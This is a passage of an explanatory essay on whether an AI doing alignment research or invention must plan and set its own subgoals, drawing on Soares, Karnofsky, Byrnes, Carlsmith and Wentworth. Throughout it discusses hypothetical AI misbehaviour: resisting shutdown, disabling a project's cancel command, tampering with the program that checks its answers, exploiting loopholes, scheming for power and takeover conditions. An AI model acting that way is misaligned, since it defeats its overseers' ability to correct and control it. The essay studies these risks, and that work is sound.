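# Must AI plan and set its own subgoals to do alignment research or invent new technology?

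## The question and its terms

In means-end reasoning, someone compares the current situation with an outcome they want and chooses steps they expect to close the gap. People use it for everyday tasks, such as catching a train, and for complex ones, such as designing a particle collider. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether an AI could make a real advance in science or technology without it, that is, without planning towards an outcome and setting itself intermediate goals that nobody assigned.

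The question matters most to people who do alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to check that they do. Many of them hope to hand much of this work to AI. But if inventive work needs an AI that sets its own goals, developers would have to make such an AI safe before they could use it to learn how, and alignment research has not yet solved that problem. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, thinks this difficulty is real and deep. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote up their exchange as *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, thinks it is possible but much less likely, at least under some ways of training. Both mean research by an AI that has many new insights, challenges the existing paradigms and moves on to new ones, which excludes a tool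 that completes a programmer's lines.

### Reasoning from ends to means

One of the clearest accounts of means-end reasoning comes from the General Problem Solver, a computer program that Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw wrote in the late 1950s. It worked on puzzles and logic problems by a method they called means-ends analysis. *Problem Solving and Learning* (Anderson, 1993) describes the method in its general form. The solver has descriptions of the current state and the goal state, and a set of operators, which are actions that turn one state into another. Each operator has preconditions, which must be true before it can apply. The solver finds the largest difference between the two states and looks for an operator that reduces that kind of difference. If the operator's preconditions hold, the solver applies it and compares the states again. If they do not hold, meeting them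 becomes the next subgoal, and the solver runs the same procedure on that subgoal.

Newell and Simon illustrated this with a father who has to take his son to nursery school. The difference between what he has and what he wants is one of distance. A car can reduce that difference, but his will not start and needs a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, but the people there do not know that he needs one. This is a difference of communication, which a telephone can reduce. The father now wants a telephone, though nobody told him to want one, and he wants it only to get his son to school.

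A subgoal can require subgoals of its own, sometimes several levels deep. Anderson describes a person solving the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks of different sizes between three pegs. The person wanted to move disk 4 but found disk 3 in the way, so they decided to move disk 3, then found that disk 1 was blocking it. Anderson and Nicholas Kushmerick found that the time people take over a move in this puzzle correlates strongly with the number of subgoals they must set before making it, so this kind of planning has a measurable effect even when the planner says nothing aloud.

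When the Association for Computing Machinery gave Newell and Simon its Turing Award, it credited them with showing that mechanisms such as means-ends analysis are sufficient to solve interesting problems. The dispute about AI is over whether such mechanisms are necessary. Anderson thinks means-ends analysis is the main human method of solving problems, and probably innate, but does not think it organises all human problem solving. In Edward Thorndike's experiments of 1898, cats got out of puzzle boxes by trial and error. The movements that happened to work grew stronger with repetition, and according to Thorndike the cats did no problem solving.

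Newell argued in 1980, as Anderson reports, that routine problem solving involves less search than the effortful kind. Experts have learned which operator applies in familiar states, but they have to search again in unfamiliar ones. An AI that has learned from an enormous record of human work might likewise get a long way by recognition. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is over whether recognition could also produce an invention, which is unfamiliar by definition. Anderson also notes that some of the more insightful solutions come when the solver represents the problem in a new way. Means-ends analysis does not explain where the new representation comes from, since it takes the states and operators as given.

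### Goals, horizons and world models

A final goal is an outcome that someone pursues for its own sake. Suppose, for simplicity, that getting the boy to school is a final goal for the father. Getting a battery and getting to a telephone are then subgoals, or instrumental goals, which he pursues because they help him achieve another goal. His world model is whatever lets him predict that a call will bring a mechanic and that a battery will start the car. An AI's world model is any internal means of predicting the results of an action.

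His horizon is that morning. For an AI, "horizon" can mean how far into the future developers look at consequences when training the system, or how far into the future the consequences are that the finished system acts to bring about. The two can differ, and developers control the first directly but have to infer the second.

Convergent instrumental goals are subgoals that are useful for nearly every final goal. Getting money is one example, because money helps with almost any errand, whereas a telephone helps with particular errands, such as getting a child to school. Soares and Karnofsky's examples are preserving one's options, gaining control of resources that have many uses, and avoiding being turned off. None of these requires malice. An AI with a harmless final goal could still have a reason to resist shutdown, because it couldn't achieve that goal while turned off.

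A system can act sensibly without planning. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith defined a planner as a system that uses a world model to select actions whose outcomes rate highly by its criteria. The system can use any algorithm, as long as it fits this pattern closely enough for people to predict its behaviour on that basis. MuZero, a program that learns a model of a board game or video game and uses it to plan its moves, meets the definition, but a thermostat does not. Carlsmith left open whether AlphaStar does. This program plays the strategy game StarCraft with long, flexible strategies, but it may do so without anything much like a representation of their distant consequences.

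Explicit planning is a narrower notion. The system must represent the outcome and several ways of reaching it, and compare those ways, either in written text or in the activity inside its network. The father plans explicitly if he compares a taxi with a repair and picks the one he expects to get the boy there sooner.

### Being able to plan and acting on a plan

In a later essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith distinguishes the ability to plan from behaviour that results from planning. An AI has this ability if it can search over plans for reaching an outcome, choose among them by some criterion, and carry out its choice. It may still act without using the ability in a given case. A large language model, a neural network that produces text, might be able to write an effective plan and yet produce its output without predicting what the output will cause or ranking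 the possible consequences. Similarly, someone who can plan a trip to New York still pulls a hand off a hot stove by reflex.

This limits what researchers can learn from an experiment. If they ask a model for a plan and get a good one, they learn that the model can plan. To learn whether planning drives its behaviour in another task, they have to look for planning during that task, for instance by disrupting the planning and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

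### Four claims

The worry that an inventive AI must be a dangerous one contains four separate claims about any system that can do such work:

1. It must reach outcomes despite new obstacles.
2. It must do so by explicit planning.
3. It must set subgoals that nobody gave it.
4. Some of these subgoals will be lasting or dangerous.

Suppose a carmaker asks an AI to design a lidar (a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser light) with the same range as its current one at a fraction of the price. The obvious saving is a cheap laser, but its wavelength drifts as it warms up, and the narrow filter that keeps sunlight out of the detector then starts to block the laser's light too. Any system that delivers a working sensor has to overcome this obstacle and any that follow, so the claim about obstacles is hard to deny for this kind of task.

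It does not follow that the system has to plan. A factory could build hundreds of random variations on a prototype, test them all in heat and bright sun, keep the best and vary those again. Designs that drift would be dropped, and the survivors would have overcome the obstacle even though nothing in the process predicted it or weighed remedies. This is closer to Thorndike's cats than to the father and his car. The distinction is less clear if the factory tests its variations in a simulator, because the process then predicts results before anyone builds anything, which is part of what a planner does. A clearer example of solving the problem without planning would be an AI that has learned from thousands of earlier sensors and goes straight to a wider filter, as an experienced engineer recognises a familiar fault.

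Now suppose the AI does plan. The engineers might describe the drift to it, list three remedies (cool the laser, widen the filter, or buy a laser that drifts less) and ask which gives the cheapest sensor that still meets the specification. The AI predicts the result of each and picks one. This is explicit planning, but people set every goal. A planner can also work without intermediate goals, by comparing whole sequences of actions on their predicted end results. However, planning can easily lead to setting subgoals. The General Problem Solver automatically turned unmet preconditions into subgoals, and an AI that planned the same way would set itself a new subgoal whenever an action it needed had an unmet precondition.

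Suppose it does, and that it needs to know how far the laser drifts at each temperature before it can choose a remedy. It adopts the subgoal of measuring the drift and books a test chamber, though nobody told it to do either. This subgoal is harmless and ends once the drift is measured. The AI would have a lasting subgoal if it kept the chamber afterwards in case a later step needed it. It would have a dangerous one if it disabled the command that lets the engineers cancel the project, reasoning that a cancelled project yields no sensor.

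Whether an AI seeks power depends on more than whether it has subgoals. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* lists conditions for the extreme case, in which an AI tries to take over the world. One is the AI's time horizon. If an AI has five minutes to fetch a coffee and can't take over the world in that time, trying to do so won't help it. Other conditions include how satisfied the AI would be with the best harmless option, how averse it is to the acts a takeover would involve, how likely it thinks success is, and how much it minds failing. An AI could invent its own subgoals and still meet none of these conditions.

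Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, an AI's notes might show that it set a subgoal without showing whether the subgoal outlived the task. Finding a successful AI that plans also doesn't show that AI must plan, since another might succeed without planning. A single such case would refute the general claim, at least for problems of that difficulty.

### Where the planning can sit

The systems now in dispute are mostly large language models, which developers train in stages. They start with pretraining, adjusting the network until it is good at predicting the next fragment of text across a vast collection of human writing. Much of that writing records people pursuing goals and getting round obstacles, so a network that predicts it well may pick up patterns of planning even though no one has trained it to achieve anything. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model makes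 many attempts at a task, a person or a checking program scores them, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. The model does learn from results at this stage, but the training strengthens whatever worked, whether or not it involved planning.

Developers then run the model as an agent inside a scaffold, an ordinary program that calls the model repeatedly, stores the results and passes on tasks, sometimes to other copies of the same model. Such agents made discoveries in mathematics and science in 2025 and 2026.

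With this arrangement, an engineer, the scaffold, or the model could do the planning in the lidar project. An engineer could divide up the work and give the model one narrow question at a time. The scaffold could run a fixed routine that prompts the model for ten designs, simulates them, and sends the best two back for improvement. Or the model could receive the whole assignment and decide what to do first. Real projects mix these approaches, and the mix matters for safety because an engineer can read and rewrite a scaffold's routine far more easily than a plan inside a neural network.

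If a scaffold does the planning instead of the model, the combined system still plans. According to Carlsmith's report, a system of many interacting parts can plan even if none of the parts does. The four claims may then be false of the model but true of the model and its scaffold together, so anyone who tests them has to say which system they mean.

Restricting an AI to giving advice does not settle the question either. Carlsmith's definition excludes a system that only writes plans, unless it selects them to promote its own objectives. But *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* locates the problem of goal-directedness both in AI agents and in an oracle, an AI that only outputs plans that would work. If the oracle's lidar plan includes a step that secures far more computing power than the sensor needs, and the engineers follow it without understanding why the step is there,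 the extra computing power is still secured.

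## The argument that hard research requires planning

People who think an inventive AI must plan give different arguments for that view. Soares starts with what researchers do when they have no precedent to follow. Other alignment researchers start with the nature of large scientific projects. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, asks where an AI's competence comes from. These arguments overlap, but they don't all support the same conclusion.

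### Running out of patterns to copy

Soares moderated an early round of the dispute in September 2021, when Ngo and Yudkowsky debated in writing how capable an AI could become without pursuing goals in the world. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thought that an AI trained to prove theorems could far surpass any person and still have no goals outside mathematics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that Ngo was underestimating how much different abilities have in common. He thought that just as a system trained to drive red cars well can also drive blue ones, a system that proves theorems draws on the reasoning people use to chip handaxes and deal with other people. Ngo suggested discussing what science and taking over the world have in common, and Yudkowsky said he hadn't had much luck explaining that to anyone.

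In a more detailed exchange a year later, Soares and Karnofsky agreed that training an AI on results, and rewarding it for ambitious things people couldn't do, would push it towards convergent instrumental goals. Developers would also try to train it out of obviously dangerous acts, such as designing and releasing a bioweapon. But overseers can only punish what they notice, so the AI might learn only to avoid getting caught. Karnofsky therefore proposed a training method that seemed to him among the safer ones, to see whether Soares would still expect trouble.

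In this method, developers build a language model about a thousand times the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and train it to predict text. Karnofsky and Soares assume, for the sake of argument, that this alone makes the model able to do the work of a top alignment researcher. The developers then use a tiny amount of reinforcement learning, about ten attempts, to get it to act exactly as a particular researcher, Alice, would. Alice removes obstacles and gathers resources like anyone else with a project, but she wouldn't release a bioweapon. Both agree that a fully faithful copy of her would be safe.

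Soares doubts that the training would produce a faithful copy. He pictures the network as many small pattern-matchers, each of which gains influence when it helps the network predict correctly. The patterns that win early on are shallow, such as that Alice says blue when asked her favourite colour, or that she moves on to the next neuron in an AI's network once she has worked out what one does. These patterns soon stop helping, and the network can then improve only by predicting what Alice does in situations that are new to everyone. For example, after decoding every neuron in an AI's network, she has to work out how they fit together, and neither her boss's plan nor her own earlier steps tell her how to do that.

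According to Soares, the patterns that still help at that point are the ones people use to get difficult things done. They form a picture of the whole problem and why it matters, find and remove obstacles, and gain knowledge and options. Pretraining gives the network plenty of practice at predicting these habits. If it has learned them, it can predict a sensible new step for Alice. Otherwise, its version of Alice decodes the first neuron again, picks a neuron in some unrelated network, or writes pages about her work so far without getting closer to a next step.

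Soares has no proof that these are the only two possibilities. Karnofsky puts Soares's confidence in the overall view at about 85%. That confidence comes largely from a game Soares plays against himself. He thinks of a way the imitation could go wrong after training, and an imaginary opponent points to training data that would have corrected such a stupid error. He then looks for a subtler error that the same data would have missed, and continues until one side has to appeal to something far-fetched. Soares admitted that the moves are all invented and that it is hard to agree on which side's are more far-fetched. The game may sharpen his intuitions, but it can't rule out a way of doing Alice's work that he hasn't thought of. Karnofsky, who has a different view of how creative work gets done, thought that someone who went through it all in detail might reach 70%. They also discussed what future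 research by AI might change their minds.

### The failed proof

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, gave an example of these habits in a comment on *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*. He had spent several weeks trying to prove that a certain probability distribution must take a specific form, and had become convinced that it doesn't. He wrote that the key step then is to ask why you wanted the result. If the specific form would have had useful properties, for example, you can look for a more general form that has a weaker version of them.

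The father in Newell and Simon's example would do much the same if the repair shop were closed. He would remember that he wanted the battery only to get his son to school, and call a taxi. Wentworth says that researchers change routes in this way, within minutes on small steps and over years on whole approaches, and that they need to do so only when they don't know the right route in advance.

The same move could be dangerous when an AI makes it. Suppose an AI is asked to work out corrigibility, the property of accepting correction and shutdown, and finds that nothing can satisfy the original definition. If it then asks what it wanted corrigibility for and how else to get that, it will tend to find loopholes. Wentworth thinks loopholes are especially likely where the AI's own goal differs from the one its developers intended. Soares has a similar worry about reflection. Researchers often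 have to ask what a project is really for, and he thinks that question is hard to separate from what they really care about. An AI that keeps asking what its project is for could end up revising its view of what it cares about.

Soares also has to explain why the AI wouldn't pick up Alice's decency along with her habits of getting things done. He argues that decent behaviour is compatible with almost any goal. Even if Alice secretly wanted to turn the world into paperclips, she wouldn't murder strangers for their money, because that would be a bad way to pursue her goal. The AI can therefore predict her correctly without learning what she cares about. Soares also expects the AI to correct mistakes in its habits of getting things done, because it will notice that it isn't making progress, but he sees nothing that would similarly correct mistakes in its scruples.

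If Soares is right about Alice, the AI must set subgoals that nobody gave it, since gaining options and removing obstacles are such subgoals. His argument doesn't show that the AI must plan explicitly, because a network could learn habits that usually advance a project without comparing plans. To conclude that the AI would be dangerous, he also needs his claim that scruples are harder to learn than habits of getting things done, and Karnofsky disputes that too.

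Wentworth gives the argument less weight than Soares does because they disagree about what makes research slow. Soares thinks the slow part is noticing that a model is wrong and letting go of it. Wentworth thinks it is finding correct pieces of a model among an enormous number of possibilities, after which a competent researcher replaces the wrong parts fairly quickly. If Wentworth is right, an AI might do most of the slow part by recognition or search, while people decide when to abandon an approach and what to try next. That could work for large changes of direction, which come every few months, but it would be clumsy for small ones, which may come several times an hour.

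In a later post, *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Soares made a simpler argument, which he described as almost tautological. His examples of long-horizon tasks included new large-scale engineering projects and long series of novels with a lot of foreshadowing. He says that an AI "wants" an outcome, in a behaviourist sense, if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacles. We might start to say that a blender wants to blend apples if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

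If that is what wanting means, an AI that can finish long projects in the real world will almost certainly want things. But the definition doesn't depend on how the AI finishes them, so the lidar factory that works by trial and error would also count as wanting a cheap sensor, as long as it kept finding one whatever went wrong. Soares's near-tautology therefore supports only the claim about obstacles.

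### Tasks that people can describe only by their outcome

Other alignment researchers start from the same point about obstacles and try to extend it by examining the work itself. They consider projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a cure for cancer, which take many people several years, and they think useful alignment research is just as hard. Such a project allows a vast number of actions, but very few sequences of them succeed. The obstacles vary, and many are unlike anything the AI met in training.

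People also can't say in advance how to do the project, only what result they want. Nobody knows the steps for curing cancer, so the request has to be something like "remove all the cancer cells and leave the patient otherwise unharmed". These researchers argue that an AI that could reliably meet such requests must have some way of recognising which actions lead to success. There is no limit to the obstacles it might meet, so it can't have memorised a response to each one and must work out responses as it goes. They call such an AI approximately consequentialist, meaning that one can describe its behaviour well as choosing actions for their outcomes.

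They also give a formal condition that a goal of this kind should meet:

MI(actions; goal | future state) ≤ ε

MI is mutual information, a measure of how much learning one thing reduces your uncertainty about another. The vertical bar means "once you know", and ε is a small number. So once you know how things turned out, learning the AI's early actions tells you almost nothing more about whether it achieved its goal.

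In the lidar project, if the goal is a sensor with a certain range and price, you can find out whether the AI succeeded by testing the finished sensor. It makes no difference whether the AI cooled the laser or widened the filter. But testing the sensor won't show whether the AI obeyed the rule "never disable the command that cancels the project". To check that, you have to look at what the AI did along the way. These researchers treat such rules as constraints and describe them with the reverse condition, which is that once you know the early actions and their immediate results, you learn almost nothing more from the final outcome about whether the AI obeyed.

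The researchers define the goal in this condition as something represented inside the AI. This causes a problem if the project fails and leaves a heap of parts, because you may learn much more about what the AI was trying to build from its actions than from the heap. The condition works better if "goal" means whether the result meets the request. But then it describes only how to judge success, and the lidar factory meets it too. The condition does not require explicit planning.

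### Storing responses or working them out

The same researchers use an argument about computation to get from outcomes to planning. Finding a way round any particular obstacle takes some computation, whether during training or when the obstacle turns up. There are so many possible obstacles that preparing for all of them would take a huge amount. An AI that deals only with the obstacles it meets, as it meets them, needs far less. They conclude that for tasks like these it is more efficient to develop an AI that works out its responses on the spot.

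Whether this is right depends on the obstacles. If the right response to an obstacle depends only on its kind, one stored response for each kind is enough. For example, a project that meets ten obstacles in a row, each one of twenty kinds, could face 20^10 (about ten trillion) different sequences. No one could prepare a separate response to each sequence, but twenty stored responses would cover them all.

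The AI needs more stored responses if obstacles interact, so that how it deals with one affects what will work on the next. In the lidar, for example, a wider filter lets in more sunlight, which may rule out some ways of picking up a weak signal. If the right response depends on the current obstacle and the one before it, the AI needs 400 stored responses. If it also depends on the one before that, the AI needs 8,000, which a large network can easily store. The number gets back to around ten trillion only when the response depends on everything that has happened so far. Engineers try hard to avoid that, partly by dividing a machine into separate parts so that a change to one won't upset the others.

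It also matters how often the same obstacles come up, because a stored response has to be worked out only once, while a fresh one has to be worked out every time. Suppose a million copies of a model each meet ten obstacles, all drawn from the same twenty kinds. If the copies work out every response on the spot, they do so ten million times, whereas training would have to work out only twenty responses to store. Judged only by the amount of computation, working responses out on the spot is better only if there are more possible obstacles than the AI will ever meet.

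The argument is stronger for new kinds of obstacles, because stored responses don't work against them. The longer a project lasts, the more likely it is to meet one. If each obstacle independently has a one in twenty chance of being new, a project with ten obstacles has about a 60% chance of meeting nothing new, and a project with a hundred has about a 0.6% chance. An AI that could handle only familiar obstacles would almost never finish the longer project.

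Trial and error can also deal with new problems if trials are quick and inexpensive. It will usually fail if very few approaches work and each attempt takes a year in a laboratory. The case for explicit planning is therefore strongest for projects in which the obstacles are new, the decisions affect one another, and testing an idea is slow or expensive. Curing cancer is probably such a project, but finding a faster algorithm may not be, since a computer can test thousands of candidates a day.

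### Learning what nobody knows yet

The same researchers give a separate argument that the AI must set its own subgoals. A project like this needs facts and skills that no one has when the AI finishes its training. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley could work out how nerve cells send signals because someone had noticed that some squid have nerve fibres large enough to insert an electrode into. Scientists on the Manhattan Project had to invent Monte Carlo methods, which use random sampling to estimate quantities that are too hard to calculate directly. In each case somebody had to realise what was missing and work to get it. If the AI does this itself, it is setting its own subgoals.

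A person could choose what the AI should learn, but would need to understand both the problem and the gaps in the AI's abilities. These researchers expect that to slow everything down. If the person didn't understand the problem and approved whatever the AI proposed to learn, the AI would in effect be making the decisions, although the person might still veto something obviously harmful.

They accept that this is a trade-off between speed and safety, and they define a useful AI as one that could do alignment research, or help people do it, thirty times as fast. If human decisions take up even a tenth of a project's time today, the project can't go more than ten times as fast, however quickly the AI does everything else. But if a threefold speedup were enough, people could keep deciding what the AI should learn. So the argument shows that an AI must choose its own subgoals to do research extremely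 fast, but leaves open whether it must do so to make the discoveries at all.

Speed matters because of competition. If one developer keeps people in charge of every decision and another doesn't, the second may get there first.

These researchers think learning could also make the AI dangerous. Suppose developers train an AI on hard puzzles and penalise it whenever they catch it tampering with the program that checks its solutions. This might teach the AI not to tamper, or it might only give it the false belief that tampering doesn't work. The AI would behave the same way in training in either case. But an AI that does research keeps learning, and it may later discover that tampering works.

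They accept that an AI of this kind might have constraints as well as goals, just as people do, but they worry that simple constraints are easy to get round. An AI with a rule against saying anything false can still mislead people by choosing which true things to say. A more useful rule, such as "don't manipulate this person", is harder to state without mentioning outcomes, like whether the person ends up with less accurate beliefs.

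An AI might pursue whatever goal a task calls for without keeping any goal from one task to the next. People who expect AIs to have lasting goals reply that this state is unstable. Someone who drops everything whenever they see ice cream will be worse at everything else they do, and will try to correct the habit once they notice it. Likewise, an AI with a long research project would have a reason to get rid of passing goals that interfere with it. This seems plausible, but nobody has shown how strong this pressure would be, or that an AI could change itself in this way.

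### Where the competence comes from

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, Byrnes asks how an AI that does something impressive, such as inventing a new scientific theory or running a successful company for years, found the right actions. It would almost never find them by choosing at random, and he argues that only two explanations work in practice. Either the AI has something like desires about the future and searches for actions that will fulfil them, which he too calls consequentialism, or it imitates people who already knew what to do.

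Byrnes thinks that today's language models mainly imitate. A pretrained model outputs its prediction of what a person would write next. He thinks that people copy others because they want to, not automatically, and that the wanting comes from the brain's reward system. For example, they may take up skateboarding because someone they admire does it, and lose interest if someone they despise does it.

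*Foom & Doom 2* (2025) argues that when a language model outputs a step in a skilful plan, 99% of the explanation is that a human would have written it in similar circumstances. It predicts that for a future type of AI, which it calls brain-like, 99% of the explanation would instead be that the step belongs to an explicit plan that the AI wants to carry out because of the rewards it has had.

To support the first 99%, Byrnes gives figures, which he says he more or less made up, for the chance that a model will correctly prove a difficult theorem. The chance is 10^-50 before training and 0.1% after pretraining. Training on people's or AIs' ratings raises it to 1%, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers raises it to 30%. If we count each doubling of the chance as one bit, pretraining adds about 156 bits and later training about 8, so pretraining accounts for 95% of the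 improvement, close to what he says.

On the podcast Doom Debates, Byrnes also mentions research results, including a study that found that models trained by reinforcement learning rarely produce an answer the original model wouldn't have reached within a thousand tries. A thousand tries corresponds to about ten bits, since 2^10 is roughly a thousand.

But this way of counting may overstate how much pretraining contributes to planning. Many of the 156 bits must go on things like spelling, grammar and mathematical notation, which a model needs for any proof, planned or not. The last eight turn a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts into one that succeeds nearly a third of the time. Byrnes says that models learn in this last stage to notice that they are on the wrong track and try something else, which sounds a lot like what Wentworth did after his failed proof. A model could therefore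 get most of its ability from imitation but much of its planning from reinforcement learning. Byrnes accepts that his rule of thumb may stop being true as developers do more reinforcement learning, and says that people should worry more about language models if it does.

### Inventing things from scratch

Byrnes argues from human history that imitation won't be enough. People invented language, science and the modern economy without examples to copy. If we sealed millions of language models in a box with a virtual world to explore, he doesn't think we would find new sciences inside after thousands of years.

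Byrnes argues that the models couldn't fit centuries of new ideas into the text they read as they work, so the box would have to keep updating their networks. Something would then have to decide which ideas to keep, and the models couldn't copy people's decisions, because nobody has worked in the fields they are inventing. If they kept whatever seemed right, he thinks their mistakes would build up until nothing worked. They would have to keep the ideas that led to good results, and as the updates went on, they would retain less and less of what they had learned from human writing.

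One reply is that models could leave each other notes. Byrnes answers with another thought experiment, in which capable adults from a century before anyone invented linear algebra each get an hour to work on it and leave notes for the next person. He thinks they would never invent it, however many people took part, because getting used to all the concepts they would need takes much longer than an hour. If the same is true of language models, a scaffold that saves notes between calls won't be enough for this kind of invention. But Byrnes is only guessing about the people, and his guess may not apply to models, which can read far more in an hour than a person can.

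Byrnes concludes that we will get AI that plans whether or not language models get far beyond what people know. If they keep relying on imitation, they never will, and someone will eventually build a different kind of AI that does. If they do get that far, it will be because someone found a way to make them consequentialist.

This depends on what Byrnes means by "consequentialist." On the podcast he applies the word to evolution, because evolution keeps changes that work. But evolution has no desires and doesn't compare plans. If the box only needs a process that keeps the ideas that work, an ordinary program with a good test might supply it, and the claim about explicit planning doesn't follow. To support that claim, Byrnes has to show that the models themselves must have plans they want to carry out, as he expects of brain-like AI. He would probably reply that selecting for results over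 such a long time would turn the models into planners anyway. He does say that they would get more and more ruthless, but nobody has run anything like the experiment.

Byrnes uses "ruthless" to mean that the AI would pursue its objective by any means that worked. He points out that reinforcement learning often finds loopholes in its objectives, as when a program playing Tetris paused the game forever to avoid losing. He thinks an AI that starts with "it's bad to lie" would similarly end up with "it's bad to get caught lying". Planning would then lead readily to dangerous subgoals. But Byrnes also thinks that people are consequentialists, and most people aren't ruthless. He attributes this to our social instincts, and he researches how to give an AI something similar. So on his view, planning is dangerous by default but doesn't have to be.

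He says language models might come up with an important new mathematical concept if people were already on the verge of it. But he doubts that they could then spend months exploring the concept and building new ones on it.

AI has made much larger discoveries since he said this in early 2026. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that in September, mathematicians at OpenAI directed 10,000 AI agents that solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, which had been on a list of prize problems since 2000. The agents can't have been copying a solution from a human.

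They could still have been combining techniques that people had already invented. In a 2026 forum discussion, *creative math research by ai as the latest sign of the end*, one contributor argued that AI was good at applying known methods in unexpected places but hadn't yet produced new ways of looking at a subject. Another, who had done a doctorate in a related area, thought AI was also surprisingly good at finding examples that disprove a conjecture, and that this ability was new.

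Yudkowsky had allowed for something like this in 2021, when he told Ngo that an AI might be able to prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach by memorising a huge number of fairly shallow patterns and searching very deeply, without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. He wasn't sure it would work, but his view of intelligence didn't rule it out. He didn't think the same would be true of alignment research, where no program can check whether an answer is right.

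## Objections to the argument

Critics of these arguments mostly accept that ambitious research keeps running into new obstacles. They dispute what the AI itself needs to overcome them, and whether an AI that has it is dangerous.

### An AI that rarely reflects

Karnofsky suspects that alignment research takes a narrower set of abilities than Soares supposes. In *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, he imagines an AI that is "dumb in many ways" and seldom asks what it is trying to achieve, yet does alignment research as well as anyone could want. Soares expects the AI's copy of Alice to reflect until it reaches situations far from anything in training, where her scruples no longer hold. An AI that reflects little would stay closer to the situations it was trained on. Karnofsky says that if he came to agree with Soares about reflection, he would also be much less hopeful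 that the scruples would hold.

Ability can be lopsided. *The bullseye framework*, an essay arguing against AI doom, cites Bobby Fischer, whose wild conspiracy theories did not hurt his chess. By the same logic, training should remove the flaws that hurt an AI's performance at its job and leave the others. The essay also concedes that developers may deliberately train a general AI in strategic planning and in getting people to do what it wants, which are the skills a takeover would need. Chess is also a favorable example for this argument, because a chess player never has to ask what winning is for, whereas Wentworth had to ask that kind of question about his failed proof.

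Soares replies that developers couldn't simply switch the reflection off, because it is part of how the AI keeps making progress beyond its training. He means that the AI would develop new concepts and new ways of thinking, as researchers often do, not that it would rewrite its own code. He adds that most people never invent anything on the scale he has in mind, and that societies that do this much new thinking go through large cultural shifts. An AI that did as much new thinking might change its outlook to a similar degree.

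The comparison with societies is suggestive, but societies' shifts take generations, and a scientist can make great discoveries without changing morally. One reader of the exchange pointed out that few top scientists seem to have gone mad or done much philosophical soul-searching. Another replied that giving some of them absolute power would still be disastrous.

Wentworth's view is somewhere between those of Soares and Karnofsky. He thinks finding good partial models is the slow part of research, which leaves more room for Karnofsky's unreflective AI. But he is no more comfortable than Soares with Karnofsky's training method, which he calls "pretty doomed" because it could fail in many separate ways.

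Karnofsky and Soares tried to agree on what would change their minds. Karnofsky listed alignment papers and write-ups he respects, and proposed that Soares should reconsider if an AI became the main contributor to work about as good as the weaker ones. The AI would have to come from training methods close to those of 2023 and still be silly in important ways. Karnofsky would reconsider if AIs were fairly often lead authors of work as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature*, but produced no alignment research of this quality. Soares was less optimistic about getting a clear signal, because he thinks a lot of admired alignment research is hopeless. Each of them could therefore take the same AI-written paper as support for his own view.

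### Steps that people can recognise but not find

Carlsmith objects that an AI need not care how the project turns out, however clever it is. He makes this case in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AIs might fake good behaviour during training to gain power.

He notes that a lot of alignment work consists of short tasks. An AI can run a brief experiment, find bugs in a program, try to break through a security measure, or draft a paper while people and other AIs comment on it. To him, none of these tasks seem to require an AI that cares about the distant future. People can look after the distant future themselves, for instance by checking that nothing the AI proposes would poison the drinking water a century from now.

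Some tasks may be both long and beyond human ability. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but has no idea how. They ask an AI for a plan, and then for the next step each time circumstances change. The AI can find steps that work, but it cares only about whether the person approves of its latest proposal, and it isn't powerful enough to seize control of how they give approval. If the person can recognise good steps, the AI's best way to win approval is to propose them, and enough good steps may make the person a billion dollars.

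One objection is that if you reached an outcome you couldn't have reached alone, you must have used a superhuman intelligence aimed at a distant goal, which is what people fear. Carlsmith thinks this confuses reasoning about the future with wanting something from it. The AI thinks about next year, but only in the ways you reward, and it wants only your approval today, so it has no reason to gather power for later. In a footnote, he suggests that we could see it as a succession of agents, each of which cares about a single step. Such an AI might plan explicitly and set itself subgoals while working on a step, but it would have no use for them afterwards.

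Carlsmith also thinks that some failures of this arrangement would be mild. If the AI learned to win approval with persuasive plans that don't work, the result would be wasted money rather than a takeover.

He then gives four reasons why someone might accept all this and take little comfort from it:

- People may be unable to check the steps that safety really depends on. Yudkowsky's favourite example of such a task is building nanotechnology that people can steer.
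- Developers may be unable to make an AI that cares only about approval, since they have little control over which goals an AI ends up with.
- Someone could easily turn the AI into one that pursues distant goals. Yudkowsky says that a planner is one line of code away from being something dangerous, because a simple program could carry out whatever it proposed. Carlsmith agrees about the risk, but says that a system people could misuse is different from one that is itself hard to align.
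- Other methods, such as training an AI directly on long-term results, may work better and win out.

Carlsmith expects that people may well train AIs with long-term goals anyway. Companies want profits over a year, and even training an AI to be harmless teaches it to care about distant outcomes, since its developers want it to refuse to help with a bomb that won't go off for a decade.

### Whether the overseer can tell

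Byrnes develops the worry about checking in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (2023), a critique of a training method close to Carlsmith's idea. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, an AI research organisation, had argued for the method in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, where they gave most of the credit to the researchers Paul Christiano and Jonathan Uesato. Byrnes examines Karnofsky's later version.

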